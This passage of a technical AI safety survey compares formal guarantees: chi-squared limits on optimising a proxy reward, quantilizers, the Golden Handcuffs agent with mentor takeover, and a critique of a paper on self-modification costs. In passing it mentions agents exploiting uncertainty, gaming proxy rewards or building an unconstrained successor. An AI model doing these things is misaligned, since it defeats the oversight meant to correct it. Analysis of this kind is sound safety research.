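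This follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The earlier chi-squared bound on expected payoffs implies that the remainder contributes at most √((1 − r²) × X) to the proxy gain, so the rest must come from the true reward.

With r = 0.8 and X = 1, the remainder can account for up to 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy's rise. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375, but if the proxy rises by only 0.5, the true reward could fall by up to 0.125. Limiting relative entropy does not give a comparable bound on the remainder. Under a limit of 1 nat, a shift toward a one-in-a-million event can move an expected value by about 95 standard deviations, whereas a chi-squared limit of 1 allows a move of at most one standard deviation.

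However, someone has to know the correlation and the standard deviations, and rare events can make the latter hard to estimate. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units, that alone gives the true reward a standard deviation of 1,000, but 10,000 trial runs would have a 99% chance of missing the event. A quantilizer doesn't require these estimates, but its base policy must be safe enough to begin with.

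### Golden Handcuffs

The imitator cannot rule out a simple change of behaviour, which is a weakness if an agent can exploit this uncertainty. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a similar uncertainty to make an agent cautious.

The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the average reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less, falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, which may be a person or a program, chooses the next action instead. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

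The first theorem, on capability, assumes that the true environment has a positive prior probability and never gives a negative reward. Under these assumptions, the number of steps in the first T on which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the fraction of such steps approaches zero as T grows.

The proof has to show that the agent doesn't stay afraid forever. Whenever the agent gives some probability to a negative reward that fails to arrive, its forecasts lose accuracy, and the total loss of a Bayesian's forecasts is at most −ln p(true environment). The expected number of steps on which fear hands control to a mentor is therefore at most

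L/(1 − γ) × [ −ln p(true environment) ],

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, this allows about 7 million steps. That is finite, but a mentor would have to be very patient.

The second theorem, on safety, requires the agent to use Solomonoff's prior. Suppose the alarm has never sounded. A short program can describe a world that is the same as before until the first alarm and gives a reward of −L forever after, so no past evidence counts against it. If such programs have a combined probability of 1/500 and L is 1,000, then after the first alarm the agent expects at most 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002, and the mentor takes over. The alarm brings the loss these programs predict closer without necessarily making them more probable, so a limit on belief change would not detect this kind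 of danger.

The same reasoning applies to events that the agent's own actions would cause. If an event takes K bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the optimising part of the agent never triggers the event before a mentor has. So if the mentors would never cause a particular simple kind of catastrophe, the agent will not cause it either.

Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L that the agent needs for this protection, which doubles the bound on the number of fearful steps. An event of 20 bits needs an L of at least a million, before allowing for the constant. The protection also fades if a mentor triggers the event and it then recurs many times. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it may never reach results that its mentors could not.

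Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent as defined, and they have not tested an approximation. The mentors must also stay safe in situations that the agent's earlier actions have created. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### A proposed cost of self-modification

*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (Buteau, 2026), a self-published paper, argues that some agents would limit changes to themselves. It concerns active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions to avoid both unwanted outcomes and uncertainty about what they will observe. Buteau claims that the more such an agent plans to change its perception, the less certain it becomes about its successor, and that the resulting penalty rises at least with the square of the change. The derivation asserts this link between size and uncertainty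 without proving it. An agent that swapped the labels on two sensors would greatly change how it perceives, yet it could predict the result exactly. Buteau's simulations, on models with 28 to 1,738 parameters, don't establish the link either, because they measure the error of an agent that expects its successor to perceive just as it does now, and that error grows with the size of the change by construction. Buteau also acknowledges that the penalty would hinder improvements to a misaligned agent, so the argument offers little assurance unless the agent starts out aligned.

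### What the guarantees restrict

| Method | What it restricts | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm bound (Bengio and colleagues) | Acts with a high estimated risk | The true hypothesis has a positive prior | The estimate is at least the true risk, with a chosen confidence |
| Pessimistic imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Relative entropy between policies | The trusted policy has a positive prior | The agent is as close to the trusted person as to the imitator, with a chosen confidence |
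| Quantilizer | The largest ratio of act probabilities | The base policy is safe | No expected cost grows by more than a factor of 1/q |
| Chi-squared limit | Chi-squared divergence between policies | The correlation between proxy and true reward is known | A minimum for the true gain |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | When the optimiser may act | The mentors are safe and L is large enough | The optimiser is never the first to trigger a simple event |

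All five approaches restrict the agent's actions. The harm bound, the pessimistic imitator and Golden Handcuffs use posteriors to determine when caution is necessary, and they put no limit on how much the agent's beliefs change when it updates by Bayes's rule. No published safety guarantee seems to come from capping the size of belief change itself.

Such a cap could even invalidate the harm bound's proof, which requires that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior does not grow on average. If the machine is dangerous, that reciprocal starts at 100. Under Bayes's rule, its average after one reading is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 856 = 100, so the condition holds. With a cap of 0.1 nats per update, the average rises to about 110, because the cap weakens the agent's response to an alarm but not to silence. A tempered posterior with the same η of 0.67 for every reading would lower the average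 to about 67, so the proof would still hold, but the agent would take longer to discard false hypotheses and the guardrail would reject safe acts for longer.
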